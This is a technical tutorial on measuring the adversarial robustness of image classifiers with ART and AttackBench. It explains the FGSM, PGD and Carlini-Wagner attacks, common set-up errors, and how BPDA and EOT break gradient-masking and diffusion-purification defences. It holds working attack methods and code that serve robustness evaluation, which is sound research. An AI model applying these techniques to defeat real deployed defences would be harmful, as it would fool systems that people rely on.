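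The measured robust accuracy also depends on how the software combines the starts. Suppose that, out of ten images, one start fools numbers 1 to 6 and another fools numbers 4 to 8. An attacker could use whichever result works for each image, so only two images are robust and robust accuracy is 20%. Up to version 1.4, ART kept only the results of the most successful start, which would give 40% here. Trusted-AI's *ART 1.5.0* notes record the change to collecting the successes of every start.

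PGD takes much more computation than FGSM. Running 50 steps from each of five starting points requires 250 gradient computations per image, compared with one for FGSM. Researchers still use FGSM for adversarial training, where they need new adversarial examples throughout training.

### The Carlini-Wagner attack and its search for c

PGD answers a yes-or-no question about a budget that the tester chose in advance. It doesn't try to find out how close the nearest adversarial example is. The L2 attack of Carlini and Wagner does. For each image it looks for the x′ that minimises

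‖x′ − x‖² + c · max(Z_y(x′) − max Z_i(x′) + κ, 0)

Z_y is the logit of the correct class, and the inner maximum is the largest logit among the other classes. The left-hand term is the squared L2 size of the change. The right-hand term is a penalty, which is positive while the correct class has the highest logit and drops to zero once another class's logit exceeds it by κ. The constant c sets the penalty's weight.

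If c is too small, the objective is lowest when the image barely changes and the penalty stays above zero. The hand-worked example shows this, with the score as the logit of class A, zero as the logit of class B, and κ = 0. For a given c, the best change is −c/2 times the weights, which reduces the score to 0.95 − 8.125c. At c = 0.08, the change is (−0.08, +0.12, −0.04, −0.06) and the score is still 0.30, so the attack fails. The score reaches zero only when c is about 0.117.

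Nobody knows the right c for a neural network beforehand, so the attack searches for it. ART starts at 0.01 and doubles c until the attack succeeds. From then on, it lowers c after each success and raises it after each failure, in ever smaller steps. With ART's default of ten tries, and assuming the attack finds the exact minimum each time, the search on this example goes as follows.

| Try | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
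|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.115 | 0.1175 |
| Reaches the boundary? | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | no | no | no | yes |

The final Carlini-Wagner change is (−0.117, +0.175, −0.058, −0.088), with an L2 size of 0.236, the smallest possible. The FGSM change that just reaches the boundary has a larger L2 size, 0.253, but its largest change to any one value is smaller, at 0.127 against 0.175. Each attack therefore produces the smaller change when measured by its own norm.

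The attack needs the smallest c that works because it uses gradient descent, which doesn't always find the exact minimum. When c is very large, the penalty far outweighs the size of the change, and the descent tends to overshoot the boundary and return a larger change than necessary. If the attack always found the exact minimum, any c above 0.117 would give the same answer.

With κ = 0, the attack stops at the boundary, where the two classes tie. A larger κ makes the model misclassify the adversarial example with some confidence, but requires a larger change to the image. In the example, raising κ from 0 to 0.2 increases the L2 size of the change from 0.236 to 0.285.

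The Carlini-Wagner attack also avoids a weakness of FGSM and PGD, which usually follow the slopes of the training loss. If all four weights in the example are multiplied by 20, the boundary doesn't move and an epsilon of 0.127 is still enough to reach it, but the score becomes 19. The probability of class A is then so close to 1 that 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly 1. A loss computed from that probability is zero, and so are its slopes, so FGSM doesn't change any pixels. The Carlini-Wagner penalty uses logits, whose slopes don't vanish in this way. For the same reason, ART's developers recommend wrapping models that return logits rather than probabilities, even for simpler attacks.

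The last repair removes the need for clipping. FGSM and PGD set any pixel value outside the valid range to the nearest limit, which can turn a step away from its intended direction. Carlini and Wagner instead use the arctanh function to map each pixel onto the whole number line, search there, and map the result back with tanh, which can't produce a value outside the range.

Nicolae and colleagues replaced the original optimiser, Adam, with a line search that halves or doubles the size of each step. By default, ART's version works on one image at a time and allows only ten iterations for each value of c, so a tester should raise that limit and see whether the changes to the image get smaller. ART's L0 version runs the L2 attack repeatedly, each time freezing the pixels that have little effect on the output, until only a small set is left to change.

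### The security curve

The script's loop prints robust accuracy at four budgets. Plotting robust accuracy against epsilon gives a security curve. An invented example compares two models on five test images. Model A, the linear classifier from above, scores them 0.95, 0.30, 1.35, 0.60 and −0.20, where a negative score is a mistake. Dividing each positive score by 7.5 gives the budget at which an attack makes the model misclassify that image: 0.127, 0.04, 0.18 and 0.08. Model B classifies all five images correctly without an attack, but an attack makes it misclassify each one at a budget between 0.06 and 0.09.

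| Epsilon | 0 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80% | 60% | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Model B | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A report that gave only the results at an epsilon of 0.05 would recommend model B, and one that gave only those at 0.10 would recommend model A, though both would be accurate. Either vendor could pick the epsilon that favors its model, so readers should be suspicious of a robustness claim at a single epsilon, especially an unusual one.

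The curve also helps expose a broken test. True robust accuracy can't rise as epsilon grows, because a larger budget includes every change that a smaller one allows. If the measured curve rises, the attack is missing adversarial examples, as FGSM did with image A. If pixels range from 0 to 1, the curve must also be low at an epsilon of 0.5, because the attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The classifier then has to give the same answer for all of them, so with ten equally common classes its accuracy can be at most 10%. A measured 30% at that budget points to an error in the set-up or to gradient masking.

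`SecurityCurve`, added to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) in version 1.5.0, runs PGD over a range of budgets and checks for signs of gradient masking. Its module, `art.evaluations`, is still in the ART documentation index. Each point on the curve comes from PGD and is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, so even a smooth, plausible curve can overstate it at every budget.

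A single run of the Carlini-Wagner attack can also produce a curve of robust accuracy against L2 budget. For each image, the attack returns the size of the smallest change it found that makes the model misclassify the image. Robust accuracy at any budget is then the share of images that the model classifies correctly and for which that size exceeds the budget.

### What ART's metrics measure

A curve requires many attacks, and some testers want a single number instead. Empirical robustness, the average relative size of the perturbation, is the simplest of ART's metrics. Nicolae and colleagues' definition averages only over the inputs on which the attack succeeded, so it can rank a less robust model above a more robust one. Suppose an attack fools one model on one image out of 100, with a relative change of 0.05, and fools another model on all 100 images, with an average of 0.06. The second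 model gets the better score even though the attack fooled it every time, so the metric is meaningful only alongside the attack success rate.

Empirical robustness also depends on how finely the attack searches. With the `minimal` option, ART's fast gradient method tries multiples of `eps_step` until one works. In the hand-worked example, with the default `eps_step` of 0.1, the attack fails at 0.1 and succeeds at 0.2. Dividing 0.2 by the input's largest value, 0.6, gives an empirical robustness of 0.33. The true figure is 0.127/0.6 = 0.21, so the coarse search makes the model look over 50% more robust than it is. A step of 0.01 would give 0.22.

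Loss sensitivity can be measured without running an attack. It is the average L2 length of the loss's gradient with respect to the input, and a smaller value means a smoother model. For the hand-worked input it is 0.28 × 4.03 = 1.12. Multiplying all the weights by ten raises the score to 9.5, makes the model's confidence almost 100%, and lowers loss sensitivity to 0.003, though the smallest change that fools the model stays the same. Loss sensitivity therefore can't rank models that differ in confidence. It may be useful for following one model during training, but even then a drop may only mean that the model's confidence has risen.

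CLEVER estimates the smallest change that could succeed, starting from the gap between the logits of the predicted class and another class. ART draws batches of random points within a chosen radius of the image, measures how steeply the gap changes at each point, and keeps the steepest value from each batch. It then fits an extreme-value distribution to those maxima and uses the fit to estimate the steepest value anywhere within the radius. The score is the gap divided by that estimate. In the linear example, the steepness is the same everywhere, so CLEVER would give exactly 0.127 for L-infinity and 0.236 for L2.

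CLEVER doesn't guarantee a minimum distance to an adversarial example, because it estimates a maximum by extrapolating from random samples. A network can have a narrow steep region that no sample touches, in which case the score is too high and an adversarial example can exist closer than it suggests. The score also can't exceed the chosen radius. With a radius of 0.1, the linear example would score 0.1. A tester should therefore report the radius and treat scores equal to it as "at least this much". Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.metrics* page describes functions that take one image at a time, with `clever_t` for a given target class and `clever_u` for any wrong class, so scoring a whole test set requires a loop.

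These three metrics describe the images that the tester supplies, while the GREAT Score is meant to describe the model as a whole. According to *GREAT Score* (2023), the method draws new images from a generative model, such as a generative adversarial network, and computes a robustness score from the classifier's predictions on them. It uses no gradients and runs no attack, so it works on models that a tester can only query, and the paper applies it to online face-recognition services. Its ranking of models on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet agreed closely with that of RobustBench, a public leaderboard based on attacks.

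Close agreement on ranking is encouraging, but the score is not a substitute for robust accuracy at a given epsilon. The method covers only L2 changes, so it is of little use for judging robustness under an L-infinity budget of 8/255. The score presumably also depends on how well the generated images resemble those the classifier will be used on. ART's documentation page for the metrics module had no entry for the GREAT Score in June 2026, so users have to read the source code.

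### Mistakes in the set-up

Many wrong results come from simple set-up errors, which can make a model look stronger or weaker than it is. A lot of these errors involve the pixel range. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 and the tester sets epsilon to 8/255, each pixel can move by only 0.03 of a level, so robust accuracy comes out nearly equal to clean accuracy. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and epsilon is 8, the attacker can replace the whole image, and robust accuracy comes out close to zero.

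Either range works if all the settings agree. For images from 0 to 255, an example in *Source code for heart_library.estimators.classification.pytorch*, from the ART-based package heart-library, sets `clip_values` to (0, 255) and `preprocessing` to (0.0, 255). The wrapper then divides by 255 before the network receives the image. The matching epsilon is 8. If clean accuracy is far below the figure from training, the pixels are probably reaching the network on the wrong scale, and there is no point in running an attack yet.

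Normalising the images before passing them to ART shrinks the real budget, as the earlier example with a standard deviation of 0.25 showed, and can also damage the images. Suppose the tester subtracts 0.5, divides by 0.25 and leaves `clip_values` at (0, 1). A dark pixel of 0.1 becomes −1.6, which the attack clips to 0, equivalent to an original value of 0.5. A bright pixel of 0.9 becomes 1.6, which is clipped to 1, equivalent to 0.75. The clipping washes out the picture far beyond the budget and causes some of the errors by itself. The `assert` line in the script would catch this. The `preprocessing` setting avoids the problem because the attack then works on the original pixels. Since version 1.5.0, ART has joined this step directly to PyTorch and TensorFlow 2 models, so the gradients pass through it correctly.

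Passing the true labels to an untargeted FGSM attack causes an error called label leaking. In the hand-worked example, the signs of the FGSM change are (−, +, −, −) when the true class is A and exactly the reverse when it is B, so the change reveals the true class. A model trained on such examples can learn to classify by this pattern instead of the image content, and will then appear robust to FGSM when it isn't. ART avoids this by default because an untargeted attack that receives no labels uses the model's own predictions. However, the attack may then correct images the model had misclassified, so the script also checks the clean prediction.

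An attack with too few steps is the hardest of these mistakes to notice, because nothing in the output looks wrong. With a budget of 8/255, a step size of 1/255 and five steps, no pixel can move by more than 5/255, so the attack never uses its full budget. Steps that are too large also weaken the attack. ART's PGD defaults are an epsilon of 0.3 and a step size of 0.1. If a tester lowers epsilon to 8/255 but leaves the step size alone, each step is about three times the size of the budget, so the attack can only jump between the edges of the allowed range and loses the benefit of small steps. The script ties the step size to epsilon to prevent this. To check whether the attack has enough steps, the tester can double `max_iter` and the number of random starts and run it again. If robust accuracy drops noticeably, the earlier figure was too high, and the tester should keep doubling until the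 figure settles.

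## Comparing the same attack across software libraries

Even with every setting right, a tester can get a wrong result because of how the attack is coded. Libraries often rewrite attacks from research papers, and two versions with the same name can differ in their loss, number of restarts or computation per step. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) measured how much these differences matter, using 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks. These came from the libraries ART, Foolbox, CleverHans, Torchattacks, DeepRobust and AdvLib, and from the attacks' inventors where they had published their own code. The study ran all 102 against five CIFAR-10 models and 35 of them against four ImageNet models. One model in each group had no defence.

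### One limit for every attack

Counting steps is a poor way to compare attacks, because a step takes more computation in some attacks than in others. A forward pass through the network produces a prediction, and a backward pass produces a gradient. Some attacks need one of each per step, while others need more or repeat the whole search several times. Cinà and colleagues therefore allowed each attack 2,000 passes per image, forward and backward combined, which is 1,000 steps for an attack that uses one of each per step. They kept the default settings of every implementation except for the Carlini-Wagner attack, which would otherwise have run far past the limit.

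The benchmark wraps the model in an object that counts the passes and stores the smallest successful change so far. When an attack reaches the pass limit, the wrapper starts returning the correct class and a gradient of zero. The attack's code can then finish without crashing but can't make any more progress.

PGD and similar attacks work within a fixed budget and don't look for the smallest change, so the researchers ran them at ten budgets. For L1, the first budget was 10. They doubled it after a failure and halved it after a success. Once they had one budget that worked and one that didn't, they used binary search between the two. With ten runs, each got about 200 passes, or 100 steps.

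### The optimality score

For each image, the benchmark takes the smallest successful change that any attack found. It then scores each attack by how close it comes to that result.

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best known change | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| Change found by the tested attack | 4 | 6 | 8 | none |

The score compares the areas under two security curves. With the best known changes, robust accuracy is 100% up to a budget of 2, then 75% up to 4, 50% up to 6 and 25% up to 8, where it reaches zero. The area is 2 × (1 + 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 5. With the tested attack, robust accuracy is 100% up to 4, 75% up to 6 and 50% up to 8, so the area is 4 + 1.5 + 1 = 6.5. The formula is

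optimality = (ρ · ε₀ − A_attack) / (ρ · ε₀ − A_best)

where ρ is the clean accuracy, ε₀ is the budget at which the best known curve reaches zero, and the two A's are the areas up to ε₀. Here the score is (8 − 6.5)/(8 − 5) = 0.5. An attack that fools no image within ε₀ scores 0, and one that matches the best known result everywhere scores 1. Averaging over the models gives what the researchers call global optimality.

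The example also shows why a weak implementation makes a model look more robust than it is. At a budget of 5, a tester using this attack would report a robust accuracy of 75%, although known attacks reduce it to 50%.

The failure on image 4 doesn't lower the score, because the best known change for that image is already 8 and both areas stop there. An attack that matched the best known changes for the first three images and failed on the fourth would score a perfect 1. One very resistant image can also raise every attack's score. If the best known change for image 4 were 80, the attack in the example would score 0.97. It therefore helps to check the attack success rate with no limit on the change, which Cinà and colleagues also report. It should be 100%, since an attacker with no limit could replace the image with a picture of something else.

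### Which attacks led

| Norm | Best on CIFAR-10 | Optimality | Best on ImageNet | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | σ-zero | 98.4% | σ-zero | 99.8% |
| L1 | PDPGD | 93.2% | APGD | 98.0% |
| L2 | DDN, tied with APGD | 92.9% | DDN | 98.6% |
| L-infinity | Targeted APGD | 97.6% | Targeted APGD | 99.2% |

APGD (Auto-PGD) is a form of PGD that adjusts its own step size. Its targeted version aims at several wrong classes in turn and keeps the best result. A follow-up paper, *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025), reports that σ-zero, DDN, PDPGD and APGD consistently did best.

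None of the top attacks uses a fixed step size, and almost all the high-ranking ones rescale the gradient so that its length doesn't affect the step size. No attack reached 100%, so combining several finds smaller changes than running the best one alone. The ranking doesn't include speed. On ImageNet in L1, APGD took about three times as long as PDPGD and scored 0.7 points higher.

### Where implementations differ

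FGSM leaves a programmer little to decide, and the versions in five libraries all averaged about 63% in L-infinity on CIFAR-10. Attacks with more moving parts varied a lot. Cinà and colleagues list five programming errors:

- The original code for the Brendel-Bethge attack crashes if its starting images don't all fool the model.
- DeepFool in Torchattacks crashes on a batch if an image's label equals the number of classes.
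- The L1 version of FAB in Torchattacks crashes because part of the code for that norm is missing.
- ART's JSMA has no untargeted version.
- The L0 version of FMN in Foolbox crashes when it projects the image back into the allowed range.

The JSMA entry is a missing feature, and the other four are crashes, which alert the tester to a problem. Differences that produce a plausible number are more dangerous because the tester may not notice them.

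ART's Carlini-Wagner attack computes gradients inefficiently. The attack needs the gradient of the difference between two logits, which takes one backward pass, but ART computes a separate gradient for each logit and subtracts them to get the same result. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, with no limit on the size of the L2 perturbation, ART's version fooled the model on 61% of the images and Foolbox's fooled it on all of them. The inefficiency makes the model look more robust than it is, though ART's version might catch up with enough extra computation.

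The loss can matter even more, so an attack's original code isn't automatically the safe choice. On ImageNet in L2, the original APGD code scored 36.2% and AdvLib's scored 95.9%. Cinà and colleagues noticed that the original used cross-entropy, the usual training loss, while AdvLib used a ratio of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by 20 doesn't change that ratio, but it can reduce the gradients of cross-entropy to zero.

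Some low scores may not reflect a weakness in the library. ART's BIM scored only 22.6% in L2, but it always uses the L-infinity norm, so the benchmark probably measured it in a norm it doesn't optimise. ART's ordinary PGD did well in L-infinity, scoring 95% on the CIFAR-10 model with a certified defence, 85% on the one with calibrated confidence and 87% on the one with a special activation function.

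### Auto-PGD in ART

The largest gap involving ART is for APGD in L1 on CIFAR-10. The original code had a global optimality of 90.9%, and ART's version had 26%. (The follow-up credits the 90.9% to AdvLib, but the per-model results fit the original code, since AdvLib's version averages about 81%.)

Cinà and colleagues traced the gap to the number of random restarts, which was five in ART and one in the other two versions. The attack has about 200 passes for each of the ten budgets, enough for 100 steps from one starting point. Running all five starts would take 1,000 passes per budget, so the attack would reach the limit after two budgets. If it succeeded at 10 and then at 5, it would report 5 even if a change of 1 were enough.

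On this account, the formula is fine, and the problem is a default that doesn't suit a fixed query limit. In an ordinary test at one budget with no limit on passes, five starts are better than one, so the 26% doesn't measure how ART's APGD performs in that kind of test.

But the per-model scores suggest that restarts are only part of the explanation.

| CIFAR-10 model | L1, original | L1, ART | L2, original | L2, ART |
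|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96% | 12% | 98% | 96% |
| Certified defence | 83% | 33% | 81% | 59% |
| Calibrated confidence | 89% | 42% | 97% | 96% |
| Special activation function | 91% | 37% | 93% | 53% |
| Adversarial training with extra data augmentation | 97% | 3% | 96% | 54% |

In L2, with the same query limit, ART nearly matches the original on two of the models, but in L1 it falls far behind on all five. On the undefended model, ART's L1 runs averaged about 1,500 of the 2,000 allowed passes, so the limit can't have cut all of them short.

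Something specific to L1 is probably involved. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) showed that earlier L1 versions of PGD were weaker than they could be because they ignored the valid pixel range when choosing a step. The linear classifier with weights (2, −3, 1, 1.5) illustrates the problem. It gives the input (0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9) a score of 1.35 and predicts class A. An attacker with an L1 budget of 0.8 who ignores the range spends all of it on the second input, which has the largest weight in absolute value. That input can only rise by 0.1 before reaching the maximum of 1, so the score drops to 1.05 and the attack fails. An attacker who takes the range into account raises the second input by 0.1 and uses the remaining 0.7 to lower the first. The score drops to −0.35, and the prediction changes to B.

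Croce and Hein built a version of APGD around this idea and used it to show that earlier work had overestimated L1 robustness. If ART's APGD lacks their step, that would explain why it does so much worse in L1 than in L2. Cinà and colleagues mention only the restarts, and nobody seems to have rerun ART's version with a single start to separate the two possible causes.

ART's release notes show no fix for this. For version 1.18.0, Trusted-AI describes the corrected L1 gradients as a change to PGD and doesn't mention APGD. NewReleases' *ART 1.19.1* lists small repairs to AutoAttack's metadata, some type annotations and the PyTorch version of PGD. It is safest to assume that the behaviour is unchanged, and users can check their installed defaults by printing `inspect.signature(AutoProjectedGradientDescent)`. Torchattacks has different defaults for APGD, with ten steps and one restart, and supports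 only L2 and L-infinity.

### How far to trust the ranking

"Optimal" in AttackBench means the best result among the attacks tried. If the true smallest changes for the four images were 1, 2, 3 and 4, an attack that found 2, 4, 6 and 8 would still score 100% as long as no other attack did better. The benchmark updates its scores when somebody adds a better attack, which lowers the scores of all the others. It includes no gradient-free attacks, which may find smaller changes on models that mask their gradients.

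The global average can hide a very low score on one model. AdvLib's version of FAB averaged 67% in L1 across the five CIFAR-10 models, but it scored between 74% and 90% on four of them and 2% on the fifth, the one with the special activation function.

Some published figures also look wrong. In the L2 results, APGD from Torchattacks made one forward pass and no backward passes per image, and fooled hardly any images beyond those the models already got wrong. Its score under the formula should be near zero, but it averages 63%, higher than Foolbox's DeepFool, which fooled nearly every image. The researchers also count 815 experiments, but their figures for the two datasets add up to 650. The Carlini-Wagner gap between ART and Foolbox also appears in the success rates, which don't depend on the formula. The larger gap for APGD in L1 hardly appears there. With no limit on the change, ART's version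 fooled 98.8% of the CIFAR-10 images and the original fooled all of them, but ART's adversarial examples were much further from the original images than necessary. A difference of a few points between two attacks means little.

The benchmark covers only untargeted attacks on image classifiers. Its models and test images are public, so someone could tune an attack to them. The researchers suggest a hidden test set as a remedy.

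### Checks for a tester

Cinà and colleagues warn on the project's website that faulty evaluations may have inflated published results. The simplest protection is to attack the same images with a second library and count an image as robust only if the classifier still labels it correctly after both attacks. This code continues the earlier script. `x_art` and `x_other` hold the adversarial images that the two libraries produced with the same budget.

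```python
robust_ok = clean_ok.copy()
for x_adv in (x_art, x_other):
    assert np.abs(x_adv - x_test).max() <= eps + 1e-5
    assert x_adv.min() >= 0 and x_adv.max() <= 1
    robust_ok &= classifier.predict(x_adv).argmax(axis=1) == y_test
print("robust accuracy:", robust_ok.mean())
```

The same wrapped model classifies both sets of images, so a difference in preprocessing between the libraries can't distort the count. The combined figure is never higher than either library's own, and since every image passes the two `assert` lines, any drop is real. The tester should also compare the two separate figures. If they differ by more than a point or two, the tester should match the loss, the number of starts and the step size, then run both versions for many more steps. If the gap closes, it was caused by too few steps; otherwise it probably comes from the loss or from the way the code chooses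 its steps.

A tester can also check which image the attack returns. Many implementations return the last image of the search, although an earlier one may have been better. If a search fools the model at step 30 but drifts back to the right class by step 50, a library that returns only the last image would report a failure, and the model would look robust on that image. The AttackBench wrapper avoids this by saving the best image found during the search. A tester without such a wrapper can run the attack with 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps and add all four results to the loop above.

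*AttackBenchLib*, by Trebiani, Cinà and colleagues, provides the benchmark as a Python package for teams that want to compare many attacks on their own models.

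## Defences that passed weak tests and failed strong ones

Running the attack from a second library catches coding errors, but both versions can fail for the same reason if the defence blocks the gradients. Since 2015, many researchers have published defences with high robust accuracy, which others then reduced to nearly zero using attacks designed for those defences. The original figures were usually too high because of gradient masking, which stops gradient attacks from finding adversarial examples that still exist.

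### Broken defences from 2016 to 2020

Defensive distillation is the best-known early case. The defender trains a network on another network's probabilities, dividing the logits by a large number, the temperature, before applying softmax. Once the network is in use, the defender drops the division, which leaves the logits so large that the probabilities round to 0 or 1 and the slopes of the loss vanish, as they did when the weights of the four-input classifier grew twentyfold. Papernot and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2015, reported that it cut the attack success rate on one network from 95% to under 0.5%. In 2016 Carlini and Wagner attacked the logits instead of the loss and succeeded 100% of the time, with or without distillation. Talluri traces the arms race between attacks and defences to that result.

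In 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Their inventors claimed white-box robustness but offered no proof. Seven of the defences masked their gradients. New attacks on these seven, within the threat model of each original paper, cut accuracy to 0% for four, to 5% and 9% for two others, and to 55% for Defense-GAN. Talluri counts all seven as broken, which overstates the attack's success against Defense-GAN. Adversarial training with PGD, which didn't mask its gradients, kept 47% accuracy, close to its inventors' own figure.

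By 2020 most people who proposed a defence knew about gradient masking and tried adaptive attacks. Tramèr and colleagues still circumvented thirteen defences from leading conferences. One was k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the k largest outputs in each layer of a network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the network's output jumps and its gradients poorly predict the effect of slightly larger changes. *Defeating Noisy Gradients*, a tutorial from the PyTorch model-testing library SecML-Torch, uses k-winners-take-all as an example of a defence that made adversarial examples harder to find without removing them.

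### Non-differentiable steps and BPDA

Many defences clean the input before it reaches the classifier, and the cleaning step often has no useful slope. Suppose a defender rounds each input of the four-input classifier to the nearest 0.1. The example (0.6, 0.4, 0.5, 0.3) doesn't change, so its score is still 0.95. As with a decision tree, moving any input by 0.01 doesn't change the score, so every slope is zero and FGSM returns the original input at every budget. The tester therefore measures perfect robustness, even at a budget large enough to replace the input entirely.

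Backpropagation multiplies the slope of the loss by the slope of the rounding, which is zero. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which Athalye and colleagues introduced, uses the real rounding on the forward pass but the slope of a similar, smooth function on the backward pass. Rounding barely changes its input, so the simplest substitute is the identity function, whose slope is 1.

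With that substitute, the attacker recovers the signs (−, +, −, −). At an epsilon of 0.14, the altered input rounds to (0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.2), which scores 0.20, so the classifier is still right. At 0.16, it rounds to (0.4, 0.6, 0.3, 0.1), which scores −0.55. So rounding helps a little, raising the smallest successful budget from 0.127 to about 0.15. In the naive test, no budget appeared to be enough.

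ART's preprocessing defences use BPDA with the identity function by default, according to Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.defences.preprocessor* page. The identity is a bad substitute if the defence changes the input a lot. For example, if a defence inverts the image before rounding it, raising a pixel lowers the value that reaches the classifier, so the identity moves every pixel the wrong way. The right slope is −1, which the tester can supply by overriding `estimate_gradient`:

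```python
import numpy as np
from art.defences.preprocessor import Preprocessor

class InvertAndRound(Preprocessor):
    def __call__(self, x, y=None):
        return np.round((1 - x) * 10) / 10, y

    def estimate_gradient(self, x, grad):
        return -grad
```

The tester then passes `preprocessing_defences=[InvertAndRound()]` when wrapping the model. This works only if the rounding happens outside the PyTorch network. Otherwise, ART treats it as part of the model and gets slopes of zero.

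### Random steps and EOT

A defence can also add noise to an image, or resize or crop it at random, each time it classifies. The slopes the attack follows then differ from one pass to the next. If the slope for one pixel averages 0.2 over the random draws, with a standard deviation of 0.5, the slope from a single draw has the wrong sign about 34% of the time, so many of the attack's steps go the wrong way.

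Expectation over transformation (EOT) averages the gradient over N draws:

g = (1/N) · Σ ∇L(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

where tᵢ is the random change in draw i and f is the classifier. If the draws are roughly normal, the average of 10 has the wrong sign about 10% of the time, and the average of 128 about three times in a million. The cost rises in proportion. The earlier PGD script needed 250 gradient computations per image, and 128 draws per step would raise that to 32,000. EOT also works against some defences with no randomness. SecML-Torch uses it on k-winners-take-all, because averaging over nearby points smooths out the jumps.

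Nicolae and colleagues describe a wrapper in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) that averages predictions and gradients over a chosen number of random transformations. ART also has expectation-over-transformation versions of particular image changes. Its *art.preprocessing.expectation_over_transformation* page describes one for cropping, and its documentation index also lists rotation and brightness. These tools apply the randomness that the tester specifies, but they don't detect randomness in the defence. A tester can check for that by classifying the same image several times and comparing the logits.

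### Vanishing and unbalanced gradients

SecML-Torch's *Defeating Zero Gradients* gives an example of vanishing gradients in which robust accuracy under PGD is 1.00. The tutorial suggests that the steps may be too small, or that the gradient may be zero and the image never changes. Printing the size of the gradient shows which explanation is correct. The remedy for a zero gradient is to use a loss based on logits, like the Carlini-Wagner penalty.

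Unbalanced gradients are harder to notice because no gradient is zero. A loss based on logits has two parts, one for lowering the correct class's logit and one for raising another's. If one part has a much steeper slope, the attack follows that part alone. In an invented example, a pixel starts at 0.50 and may move by up to 0.20, the correct logit starts at 3.0, and the rival's starts at 2.0. Raising the pixel to 0.54 quickly lowers the correct logit to 2.6, where it levels off, while the rival's logit slowly falls. Lowering the pixel raises the correct logit to 3.1, where it levels off, while the rival's logit climbs to 3.3 at 0.30. PGD from the original image raises the pixel and gets stuck near 0.54, although there is an adversarial example at 0.30.

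Ma and colleagues, who described this problem, proposed an attack that follows the gradient of one part of the loss at a time before combining the parts. An attack that started with the rival's logit would lower the pixel and succeed. With one pixel, a random start below 0.49 would also succeed, but a real network has many such pixels at once.

### Diffusion-based purification

Diffusion-based purification combines randomness with a very long calculation. It uses a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise from pictures. The defender adds random noise to the input to drown out any adversarial change. The diffusion model then removes the noise over many small steps, and the defender classifies the result. Defenders hope that the output always looks like a natural image, so that no adversarial change survives.

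DiffPure, which Nie and colleagues introduced in 2022, is the standard example. They reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). Their test used approximate gradients because computing exact ones through every denoising step takes too much memory. *ADBM* (2024) used full gradients with many EOT draws and measured about 46%.

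*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found faults in all the earlier code for exact gradients. Such code saves memory through checkpointing, which stores only the intermediate images and recalculates each step during the backward pass. The recalculation has to match the original exactly, but a widely used library rounds the time values at which it calls the diffusion model, so the two passes could use slightly different values. Some code also averaged too few draws because it purified copies of an image one at a time. Kassis and colleagues purified up to 128 copies in parallel on CIFAR-10.

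The table shows results for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity budget of 8/255, except in the last row. The classifier behind the purifier varies between rows, so small differences mean little.

| Test | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original paper, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Kassis and colleagues, one purification of the final image | 48.05% |
| The attack wins if any of 20 purifications of the final image fails | 30.86% |
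| The attack wins if any of 10 purifications fails at any step | 17.19% |
| The defence takes a majority vote of 10 purifications | 39.45% |
| Majority vote of 128 purifications, low-frequency attack | 2.73% |

The number of purifications matters because the same image can pass once and fail the next time. Suppose 15% of an image's purifications lead to a wrong answer. A test with one purification counts the image as robust 85% of the time, but an attacker who can submit it ten times has an 80% chance of succeeding at least once. A majority vote over ten purifications would almost never fail on that image. Wang, Fu and colleagues had already argued in *DiffHammer* (2024) that a single evaluation understates the risk from resubmission.

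The 17.19% seems to understate the defence's robustness somewhat. The test checks ten purifications at each of up to 100 attack steps and stops at the first failure, which gives the attacker up to 1,000 chances. An image that fails 1% of the time would probably be counted as broken. But the gradients alone made a large difference, since the same kind of test gave 36.91% with Wang and colleagues' gradient code.

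Kassis and colleagues also ran BPDA, which left DiffPure with 32.81% in the any-of-ten test and 72.27% under majority vote, so a tester who relied on it would have greatly overestimated the defence. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggests that the identity is a fair substitute for blurring filters and JPEG compression, which barely alter a clean image, but a less suitable one for diffusion purifiers, which make larger, structured changes even to clean images.

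MimicDiffusion, a later variant, generates an image from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the process. The original test didn't compute meaningful gradients through that guidance. Once Kassis and colleagues did, robust accuracy fell from 92.67% to 2.73% when one misclassification among 128 purifications counted as a failure, and to 25.78% under majority vote.

Researchers disagree about how best to attack these defences. Wang and colleagues argue that averaging over all purifications can mislead the attack, so it should concentrate on those that are already vulnerable. Kassis and colleagues reply that ordinary attacks with correct gradients work just as well. Under majority vote the evidence supports them. The two methods differ by three images out of 256 on DiffPure, and the selective attack is clearly worse on another purifier, GDMP. But in the any-of-ten test on DiffPure, the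 selective attack left robust accuracy at 10.16%, against 17.19% for the ordinary attack. Kassis and colleagues attribute such differences to chance, which is hard to accept for a gap of 18 images out of 256.

They also offer a theorem to explain why purification fails. The denoiser is a neural network that takes the attacker's image as input, so a gradient attack can steer it into producing an image that the classifier gets wrong. This refutes the claim that purification protects by construction, but only experiments can measure how often the attack will succeed.

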